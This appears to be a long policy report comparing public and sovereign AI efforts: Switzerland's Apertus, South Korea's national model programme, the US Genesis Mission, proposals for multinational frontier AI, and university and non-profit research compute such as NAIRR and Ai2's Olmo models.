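Artificial Analysis' page on Apertus 70B gives no score, so the model can't be compared directly with the current leaders on the main independent index. In Ibrahim (2026), *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses the model, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

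The most informative recent test comes from Liip, a Zurich digital agency that runs a chatbot for questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares the new Apertus with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in an OpenAI family released the same month. On 20 identical questions, marked from 1 to 6, Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15. Luna scored higher on six questions and Apertus on two, and they tied on the other twelve. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had averaged 4.90 on the same questions in an earlier test.

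Twenty questions are too few to rank the models reliably, and the models were not tested under the same conditions. Apertus used different search software and received half as much source text, because Liip was trying to keep the costs similar. The search was probably to blame when Apertus failed to name the mayor. The gap was larger in real traffic, where Liip's automatic scoring rated 59% of Apertus's answers as good, compared with 87% of Luna's. So the newest public model had improved a good deal since version 1.0 but was still behind a cheap commercial one on the sort of task a city might want it for.

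### Who uses it

By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but downloads are weak evidence of use. The project's community manager knew of at least 70 outside deployments.

The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents. The canton can run the model in-house, which suits its migration office because the office handles personal papers in several languages and needs to keep them private. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. Researchers have adapted it for medicine, and Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted it for South-East Asian languages. Anyone can chat with the new version through a service run by the group Public AI, as its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes.

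But Liip told Ibrahim that it had not yet used Apertus in any client's project, because it had not considered the model ready. Artificialy, which prefers Apertus for many translation jobs, finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks, such as comparing and booking flights.

The developers also observe much less of what their users do than OpenAI does, so they learn less from them. According to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the Swiss privacy company Proton will partly make up for this by giving the team feedback that users of its AI assistant volunteer.

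### South Korea's attempt to catch up

South Korea's national model project, which began in June 2025, set a much higher target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government chose five teams and planned to eliminate some of them in successive rounds.

The models are much larger than Apertus. Ahn and Seo (2026) of the news site iNews24 report that SK Telecom's second-round entry had 688 billion parameters. LG's AI research arm told them that small models could not close the gap with the global technology companies.

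In August 2026 South Korea's science ministry kept the teams led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped the start-up Motif. It published the full scores nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25. Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026) report in iNews24 that Motif had the best benchmark score, 24.6, but came last with both the experts and the users. SK Telecom won overall with 70.6 points, against Motif's 65.8.

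The result is odd for a project that aimed to match the leaders' performance. However, the ministry had discussed the rules with the teams beforehand, and a model that users dislike may be a poor investment whatever its benchmark scores. A public programme usually has several aims, and the team best placed to achieve one may lose on the others.

By late September the South Korean government was considering whether to hold the final evaluation of its sovereign model project. It has since decided to continue and to choose two finalists in February 2027. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government is also planning a separate frontier programme, with 4.7 trillion won from March 2027. That is a little over $3 billion, about what Anthropic spent per month on computing and facilities in the third quarter of 2026. The new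 plan suggests that officials doubt the first project will reach the frontier, although its three remaining teams have not finished.

### The Genesis Mission

The US Energy Department relies on private partners for its largest AI project, the Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The project is meant to link the supercomputers and scientific data of the department's 17 national laboratories so that researchers can train models for science and use AI agents to plan and run experiments, rather than to offer the public a rival to ChatGPT.

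In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia and Oracle had already agreed to help build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. That is about nine times as many chips as Alps has, and each is faster.

A laboratory with a machine like that could train a far larger model than Apertus. It would also have experienced staff, since the Department of Energy has run some of the world's fastest computers for decades. But the Genesis Mission does little to reduce dependence on a few developers, because those developers are among its main partners.

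### The case for a public model in Canada and the United States

In March 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security) that Canada should follow Switzerland's example. Canada had committed $2 billion over five years to AI computing, and they feared that much of it would go to American companies. They wanted universities and public agencies to build an open model and adapt it for uses such as tutoring and checking medical scans. They considered Switzerland's model, Apertus, a year or two behind those of the leading companies but more than adequate for most purposes.

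The budget is much better suited to that plan than to an attempt to reach the frontier. Two billion Canadian dollars would rent the chips for almost a hundred training runs the size of Apertus's, but cover only about two weeks of Anthropic's computing bill.

Schneier and Sanders's argument about accountability is less convincing. OpenAI flagged a user's conversations about gun violence before the user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company did not do so until after the attack. Schneier and Sanders think democratic institutions should make such decisions openly. That would be better than a secret company policy, but if the government ran the chatbot, the state itself would be reading people's conversations for signs of danger.

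The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, made a similar argument for the United States in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. It proposed that the federal government own and run data centres, cloud services, datasets and models. It also proposed regulating private AI companies like utilities, barring them from favouring some customers or owning several stages of the supply chain.

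The group reasoned that a government with its own models would not depend on a contractor whose owner disagreed with its policies. Contractors would have to offer better prices if they knew officials could do the work in-house, and officials who built models would be better at judging what companies sold them. The group also thought that if a dangerous ability appeared in a new model, public employees should be the first to encounter it. This last benefit requires a public model at the frontier, but a government could get most of the others from a model somewhat behind it.

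The idea reached a wider audience in 2026, when the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein proposed that the government develop a public-option model.

### Staff, money and political trust

Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on government supercomputers, wrote a detailed critique of the Vanderbilt paper. He was especially scornful of the hope it expressed for "more affordable mission-driven staff". People who can build frontier models can earn a fortune at Meta or OpenAI. He expects them to keep leaving the government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

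Apertus is a partial answer, because a small team at public universities built a working model. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), lists training specialists among the project's main purposes, since few students elsewhere get to work on a modern AI model. But the model was about two years behind the frontier, and companies can hire those specialists once they are trained. Lockwood is probably right about frontier models but too pessimistic about more modest ones.

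He also objects that most of the money in the Vanderbilt plan would go on duplicating data centres and models that companies already have, and only a little on the uses that would help veterans or poor families. He thinks the Energy Department's partnerships with industry are a better approach, and the Genesis Mission is close to what he recommends.

In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian makes a broader case against government models. He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, and predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. The state would have to compete for scarce chips and engineers, and politicians would want the data centres in their own districts. These problems are serious for a frontier project but hardly apply to one the size of Apertus, which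 used 4,096 chips when the world had the equivalent of millions.

Nighohossian's most worrying point is that someone has to decide which sources a model should trust, and whoever is in power may want to influence that decision. Trump has already told federal agencies what to call AI, and a president could tell a government laboratory how its model should describe an election. The Vanderbilt paper acknowledges that the government has abused people's rights before, and calls for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

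If a government published everything about its model, as the Swiss team did, outsiders could look for a political slant in the data or the training instructions, and users who disliked a new version could keep the old one. This would be a useful safeguard, but it would not stop political interference, and most people would never check for it.

### Could a state reach the frontier?

No government has yet built a model that matches the best private ones. The evidence that governments can't is weaker than critics suggest, because none is known to have tried with a frontier developer's budget. Apertus was never meant to match the best private models, and South Korea's new programme has not started.

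The largest states could afford to build their own advanced models. The $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 is less than 1% of annual US federal spending, but more than a third of annual Swiss federal spending, which is one reason some people want several countries to build a model together. For the United States, the harder problems would be hiring enough good researchers, getting chips ahead of other buyers, and making decisions as quickly as a company does. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Anthropic expects, starting late will also become a bigger disadvantage.

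A state could get much closer to the frontier by adapting someone else's open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is only a few months behind, and a ministry could download it for free. But this would give the state only partial independence, because the ministry would not know exactly what data the model was trained on and would rely on Moonshot to keep releasing new models.

### Is a model behind the frontier still worth having?

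A slower public model could still be useful if it kept companies' prices down, improved their conduct or met needs that they neglect.

There is no sign yet that Apertus has affected prices. Liip found that Apertus tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's, even though the public had already paid for the training. Luna's price could rise about fourfold before customers who considered the two models equally good would have a reason to switch. Private competition and Chinese open-weight models put much more pressure on prices. A public model may still be worthwhile as insurance in case those rivals disappear, and a smaller or more efficient version would give better protection. A government could also subsidise the running costs, but taxpayers would pay for the lower price.

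Apertus shows that a developer can respect publishers' wishes, publish its data and still produce a usable model. This example helps legislators who want to require the same of companies. Companies can reply that such rules reduce quality. The head of Singapore's project, who chose Apertus for its openness, told Ibrahim that avoiding some data affects performance. No frontier developer is known to have changed its practices because of Apertus.

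There is better evidence that a public model can meet public needs. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate migrants' papers without sending them to a foreign company. Because the canton runs the model itself, it is also safe from US orders like the one that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Any downloaded open-weight model would give the same protection, but Apertus also lets the canton find out what the model was trained on.

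Schneier and Sanders claim that a model a year or two behind the best is good enough. This is true for work like translation, because a translation that is accurate today will be just as accurate when a better model comes out, but it isn't true when the user has an opponent. A hospital whose attackers use the newest models needs to find the flaws in its software before they do, and a two-year-old model would probably miss many of those flaws.

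## Could several countries build frontier AI together?

Most countries can't afford their own frontier developer, and a model like Apertus doesn't replace access to the best models. Several groups have therefore proposed that governments pool their money, chips and researchers. The proposals differ most in whether the United States would take part.

### Dependency or weakness

The US directive of June 2026, which barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, showed America's allies how easily they could lose access to frontier AI. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had offered Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) calls the allies "mere collateral damage". In Leicht's account, officials were worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls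 because they were the strongest tool available at short notice.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between dependency and weakness. If a country relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier could copy its data, withhold the best models or switch off the service. Unlike a company that can change suppliers, citizens can't opt out of a tax office that runs on a foreign model. If a country avoids foreign models, it may fall behind in science, industry and defence.

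How bad this choice is depends on the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, a ministry can download an open-weight model and lose little. A joint project is most valuable if the gap is large and progress is fast.

Abecassis and colleagues think open-weight models are too risky to rely on. Some licences forbid military uses, and security agencies will probably press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. Moonshot was still publishing weights in November 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if developers did stop, it would be too late to start building a replacement.

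### Three designs

A blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some compute but too little to reach the frontier alone. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company modelled on the European aircraft maker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, written in 2024 and posted online in 2025) would put the United States in charge.

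| | Oxford blueprint | Airbus for AI | Belfield's allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Bridge powers, with no list of founders | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and others | The US and allies such as the UK, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia |
| Funding | Each member gives money, compute, data or staff | Public investment, promised government orders, and access to public compute and data | Governments, technology companies and large investors |
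| Legal form | Undecided, but managers would run it under government oversight | A public-private company, which could be a merger, a cooperative or a federation | A public-private partnership, like the F-35 fighter programme |
| Who holds the weights | The founders would decide; licensing is the working assumption | Anyone could download the base models, and national bodies would own their adapted versions | The project itself, or licensed organisations in member countries |
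| Private firms | Adapt the models and build products | Some join as national members, such as Mistral or Cohere | Build and run the project, and later merge their own frontier work into it |
| Route to the frontier | Pool public computers, bring researchers home and bet on new methods | Build demand with existing open models, then pre-train together | Train one model as a pilot, then build a bigger cluster every year or two |

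The blueprint leaves the most for governments to negotiate. It suggests giving members access in proportion to their contributions and bringing the researchers together at a few central sites.

In the company Tan and colleagues propose, each country would nominate at least one member organisation, such as a start-up or a public laboratory. The members would jointly pre-train models and sell them under one brand. Each member would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres, much as Iberia flies aircraft that Airbus builds.

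The company would start with ten people working for three months on existing open models. They would need about 100,000 chip-hours, a sixtieth of what Apertus's main training run used. Waiting for customers before spending $2 billion on a model is sensible, but leading developers would keep improving their models in the meantime. The company's business model is also uncertain. In the version described in the Taipei Times (2025), it would give away its base models, so any cloud company could run them and undercut it.

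In Belfield's plan, the US government would make the decisions. It would consult the allies but give them no vote, so their influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from the threat to leave. The computers would be in the United States, guarded by its security agencies. Users abroad could connect to the model over the internet, which would leave them as exposed to a cut-off as they were in June 2026. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. An ally would then have a working copy in its own territory, though it would still depend on the US government for the next model.

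### Can the bridge powers afford it?

Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost by projecting past growth forward from 2025. They start with $480 million for the hardware and electricity used to train xAI's Grok 4, excluding staff, and multiply it by 2.4 each year. For the cluster of linked chips that does the training, they start with the $3 billion of hardware behind Grok 3 and multiply it by 1.9 each year.

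| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

By comparison, the European Union has made commitments of more than €20 billion, including plans for five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were as fast as 2.5 of Nvidia's H100s, roughly the speed of its Blackwell chips, the five sites would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s. Running together for three months at 40% of their peak speed, they could do about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. Belfield expected a leading training run in about 2028 to need between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ calculations.

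Spreading a training run across several sites slows it down. In an experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Even so, the gigafactories could do about 2 × 10²⁷ calculations in three months. The blueprint is therefore right that a group of countries could pay for one very large training run.

Staying at the frontier costs far more than one training run. If final runs took a tenth of the partnership's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a partnership that spent $6.6 billion on a final run would spend about $66 billion on research compute in total. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not annual budgets and that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

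The five gigafactories would also have less compute in 2027 than OpenAI was using in December 2025. The partnership would have few customers at first, so it could use nearly all its chips for research. That would help, but OpenAI's compute has been growing fast.

The blueprint also understates the gap. Its chart lists 1,079,000 H100 equivalents for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million two months later. The chart probably counts only the clusters that Epoch AI had identified. If the United States has 75% of the world's compute, as the blueprint says, its share of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate would be about 12 million H100 equivalents.

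In a more realistic estimate from June 2026, Leicht puts the cost of a joint project at about $500 billion over four years, roughly 20 times the EU's commitments. Of this, $275–300 billion would pay for 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them, and about $25 billion would buy roughly half of the members' existing AI companies. He warns that his numbers could be well off but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

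That comes to $125 billion a year, about three times Anthropic's rate of spending on computing and facilities in the third quarter of 2026. This doesn't look excessive, since the leading developers' budgets are still growing fast. It would be about half a per cent of the combined annual GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely members. But in an interview with Reed (2026), he doubted any treasury would agree to pay, because the project has no business case and the United States could disrupt it. He also expected each six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost.

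Abecassis and colleagues hope that better methods could partly make up for a lack of compute. DeepSeek came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. Leicht responds that a company with more chips and researchers is more likely to find the next breakthrough.

The blueprint is also too optimistic about staff. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California, and it is weak evidence that such a person would move back.

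### American chips and American pressure

A project meant to reduce dependence on the United States would begin by buying American chips. It would probably also need American coding agents, AI systems that write software, because frontier developers now rely on them. Leicht told Reed that the US government was unlikely to allow this for long. It had just restricted Fable because of the model's hacking abilities, so it would probably not welcome a European equivalent it couldn't control.

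The US government could also respond by imposing tariffs, sharing less intelligence, or offering one member a better deal to leave. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since they have so much to lose. He suggests that members irrevocably commit most of their money and chips.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes a cheaper first step, in which the countries would use the parts of the supply chain they control to negotiate together for access to American models. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need. ASML has given Europe very little leverage so far, because the United States can retaliate in many other areas. A larger group might do better, and if it can't stay together for a negotiation, it would be unlikely to stay together through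 a $500 billion construction project.

### What made CERN and Airbus work

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also began because of high costs. Accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments paid for them together. They approved one machine at a time and could see how it performed before paying for the next. Belfield's pilot project copies this approach, which is a good way to limit the damage if the project fails.

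But CERN's members have little reason to keep its discoveries from one another, whereas a frontier model is worth less to its owner, commercially and militarily, once rivals have it too. Belfield himself considers this a serious weakness in the analogy. CERN has included countries that were adversaries, but he thinks a joint AI project with China would be neither feasible nor desirable.

CERN can also take its time. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started up in 2008. In AI, a different developer can take the lead within two weeks.

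Airbus is a closer match because it had to sell a product against American rivals. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, financed its early aircraft and promised orders. Governments owned many airlines, which made those promises easier to keep. Each country specialised, with Britain making the wings and Spain the tail.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the markets for aircraft and AI differ. Airlines were few and bought aircraft for decades, whereas AI companies release new models every few months to hundreds of millions of people. A government can buy AI for its own offices but can't make private businesses use it. In mid-2025 the French company Mistral had less than 4% of the chatbot market in France. Airbus didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, 29 years after its first aircraft entered service.

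AI development is also harder to divide between countries than aircraft manufacturing. A British factory can build a wing to a specification and ship it to France, but training adjusts all of a model's parameters together. Countries could still share the work before and after pre-training, such as preparing data or testing. AI developers protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret rather than patenting them. If Mistral and Cohere built a model together, for example, they would have to tell each other what makes their models good, and either could use that knowledge if the partnership broke up.

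The F-35 is a better guide to how the United States might share a technology with military value. Partner countries help pay for the fighter and make parts for it, and those that pay more get better terms. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The United States can also expel partners, as it did Turkey in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkish firms were making parts for the F-35. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

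Protecting the weights from a hostile state could require strict vetting, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and drive staff away. This conflicts with the blueprint's aim of attracting researchers by being more open than the companies.

### What governments have committed

No government is known to have funded any of the three designs. In September 2025, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* described its team as "actively incubating the idea". On a smaller scale, AI laboratories and cloud providers from several countries pooled compute for Apertus, according to Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* (2025).

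Governments have mostly spent their money at home. The EU's €20 billion for computing is the largest relevant commitment, but Chatham House puts it at about 5% of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. In June 2026, the European Commission and Canada announced separate plans for technological independence a day apart (PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026)).

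They have since moved closer together, launching an Alliance for the Future on 30 October. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint Statement* (2026) describes the alliance as a way to create "a common prosperity and economic security space". Two days earlier, *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces* (Smith, 2026) had named both subjects as central to the partnership.

The closest existing arrangement to Belfield's alliance is Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and its supply chain. The United States announced an expansion of the group in late June (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). At the time, the group's foreign members were still cut off from Anthropic's best models.

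Governments also have cheaper options. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises them to compete on using frontier AI well rather than on building it. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends buying access from several suppliers and keeping some less advanced models at home as a reserve. That would not fully protect a country from another order like the one in June, but it would cost far less than $500 billion.

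### From four projects to one

The blueprint and the Airbus plan would add a developer to the few that exist, while Belfield's plan could eventually remove most of them. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Private companies could buy those chips once the project had moved on to the next generation. OpenAI might then be unable to get the chips it needed to train a frontier model, even though nobody had banned it from training one.

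Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He lists other drawbacks: more bureaucracy, less freedom for companies to experiment, and a single approach to pre-training that might prove wrong.

He defends the idea by arguing that rising costs will leave very few developers anyway, and that a project answerable to several democracies would be better than one company or one government. The first claim is uncertain, since at least five American companies were still building large models in 2026. The second is hard to reconcile with his own design, in which the US government would make the decisions. The broader case against a single project also applies to purely national ones.

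He proposes several safeguards. Congress and the courts would oversee the project, whistleblowers would have strong protection, and the allies could object or leave. An international agency could inspect the project and the organisations that received its weights. Having many participants would also make it harder for one leader to start a training run in secret.

Congress and American courts answer to Americans, so they would do little for a Dutch taxpayer who had helped pay for the chips. The right to leave would also become less useful over time, because once the project had most of the advanced chips and the only frontier model, an ally that left would lose access to both.

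Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes a stronger safeguard as part of a proposed treaty on chips. The chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key, so each party would have a veto. He doesn't include this in the joint project, where he expects Washington to reject any voting system that could deadlock or leave it outvoted. Without a similar safeguard, the allies could criticise the project they were paying for but couldn't stop it.

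## Can universities and non-profit laboratories still do frontier research?

Most AI research costs far less than a joint project between governments would. Universities and non-profit laboratories can train small models, study how they learn, and test companies' products from outside. But they can't afford to build frontier models, and the companies that build these models rarely let outsiders look inside them. How much these limits matter depends on what the researchers want to find out.

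### How research moved to companies

In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compared universities with companies, using Computing Research Association data on new PhDs, papers from ten leading conferences, and results on 20 benchmarks. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives their main figures.

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
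|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Conference papers with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which it had the leading model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Industry displaced universities much more completely in building large models than in publishing papers. In 2020, 62% of the conference papers still had no author from industry. The benchmark figures also count models that companies and universities built together as industry models, so they overstate industry's lead.

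Computing power is a large part of the reason universities lag behind industry. In 2021, industry's image recognition models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. Canadian academics' demand for AI chips on the national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it.

According to the Brookings essay, universities probably could not leave large models to companies and concentrate on basic science, because basic and applied research overlap so much in AI. The transformer came out of basic research at Google and went into products almost immediately. Academics who avoid large models may therefore miss some basic discoveries too.

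The latest count is even more lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and five with universities, while academia alone built only one. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons such as technical advances or many citations, so the list could easily omit a modest model from which scientists learned a great deal.

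The report's figures on secrecy may be worse for researchers. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models. A university can study a model that someone else paid for, but only if it has access to the parts it needs.

### Which questions need a frontier model?

Some dangers appear only in the most capable models. Nobody could have learned from a small model exactly how good Claude Mythos Preview would be at hacking. Researchers also need very large models to test whether safety methods that work on small models still work on larger ones.

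Other questions require access to a model's internals and training data, but the model can be fairly small. Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach studied unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. They found that facts that had appeared more often in the training text were harder to remove. This matters if a court orders a company to remove information about someone from its model. The team could count how often facts appeared because it used a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer, the non-profit laboratory Ai2, had published the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this with ChatGPT. Krishnan told Ai2 that such studies are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like Ai2's.

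Researchers can also learn much with very little computing. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models, released in November 2026, that share one training recipe. Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on eight chips. A trend line through the average scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points, so a laboratory can test an idea on small models and have some confidence about the result at a larger size.

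That confidence should be limited, because the Olmicro models range only from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, while a frontier model can be about a thousand times larger than the biggest of them. Average scores also tend to rise more smoothly than particular skills do. Small models are therefore good for studying how learning works, but they are a poor guide to what the next frontier model will be able to do.

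Some important research, such as the Gender Shades tests of face-analysis products, needs no training at all.

### Public computers and their size

The main American remedy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and software. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on computing and facilities every four days.

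The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, started a smaller pilot in January 2024. Private partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft contributed resources, according to GovExec (2026). Slides from the NAIRR Pilot show that by spring 2025 the program had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way. The pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, when the NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent version (Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*).

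The centre will get $35 million over five years. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* specifies that the money pays for running the service, not for research or new machines. The number of chips therefore still depends on what government agencies and companies contribute.

A single allocation can be small. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* describes Nvidia's contribution as at least four DGX machines for at least a month. Each DGX has eight chips, so the minimum is about 23,000 chip-hours. That is enough to train the smallest Olmicro model dozens of times, but it is only a sixtieth of what Ai2 used for Olmo 3, its main language model.

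European governments have bought large supercomputers. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which opened fully at the University of Bristol in July 2025. Germany's JUPITER, partly funded by the European Union, is bigger. By late 2025 the EU had also selected 19 AI factories, which combine public supercomputers with data, training and technical help for researchers and start-ups.

| Machine | Who runs it | AI chips |
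|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 |
| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,752 |
| JUPITER | Jülich research centre, Germany | About 24,000 |
| Colossus, mid-2025 | xAI | About 200,000 |

These machines mostly use chips of the same generation, so comparing their chip counts is fair. Colossus, a single company-owned cluster in Memphis, had about 37 times as many chips as Isambard-AI.

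If Isambard-AI did nothing else, it could repeat Ai2's main Olmo 3 run in about 11 days. A training run of 10²⁷ calculations, the low end of what Belfield expected a leading model to need in 2028, would take Isambard-AI about 15 years at 40% of its peak speed. Public machines are therefore adequate for building and studying medium-sized models. Doubling or tripling their size would let more teams do this work, but it wouldn't let any of them train a frontier model.

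Some American states are also working to give researchers shared computing power. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and innovation. The design is due by 1 January 2027, but the law included no money for chips. In New York, a group of universities called Empire AI already shares a computer in Buffalo, funded with more than $400 million from the state and private donors.

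### What Ai2 publishes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, publishes everything someone would need to rebuild its models. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), this includes the training data, code, logs, tests, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

In September 2026, Google engineers rebuilt Ai2's smaller Olmo 3 model from scratch on Google's own chips, as described in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026). Their copy matched the original on text that neither had trained on. The check wasn't fully independent, because Ai2 is credited on the work, but nobody outside their developers could attempt the same with GPT-5 or Claude.

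The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Training it took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier exploratory work, which Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates can take up 82% of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, the computing would have cost about $15 million in all. Ai2 argues that publishing the exploratory work saves other laboratories from repeating it. This is a good argument for public funding, since a company's failed experiments help only the company.

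Ettinger and colleagues compared version 3.1, which had extra reinforcement learning, with other open models. These are some of their results, as percentages.

| Test | Olmo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
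| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |

K2-V2, from a group led by a university in Abu Dhabi, is another fully open model, and Stanford's Marin project also publishes its data and code. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen 3 but not the data. The jump from Olmo 2 to Olmo 3.1 shows how fast a small non-profit team can improve once the field knows that a method works. The method here was training a model to reason step by step before it answers.

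Stanford HAI even reports that Olmo 3.1 matched xAI's Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times its size, on several benchmarks. That comparison is flattering, because Olmo 3.1 was close to the leaders on exam questions but far behind them on long tasks. Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists scores of 77% on competition maths, but 0% on a hard set of tasks at a computer terminal and 0% on a test of handling customers' phone-service problems. Frontier developers now sell their models largely for work of that kind, which requires many steps and the use of tools.

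It is also a year old, and the frontier has advanced considerably since. Ai2 is working on a successor, and in October 2026 it released training software meant for models with up to about a trillion parameters (Wiggers 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*).

### What researchers have learned from open models

Scientists at KAIST, a South Korean university, used Olmo to study how a model learns facts. They restarted its training from early, middle and late checkpoints, adding new information they had written themselves. According to Ai2, they then tracked how the model learned and later forgot these facts. Each encounter made a fact slightly more likely to appear in the model's answers, but part of the gain then faded. This helps explain why models do poorly on questions about obscure subjects. The team could not have run the experiment with only the finished weights.

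Another group removed the training documents that seemed to support social reasoning, and the model's score on a test of it fell further than when they removed random documents of the same category. According to Ai2, work tracing abilities back to training text had mostly happened inside large companies. The research company Goodfire used Ai2's post-training data to study how training for wanted behaviour can also produce unwanted behaviour, and which examples cause it (Ai2).

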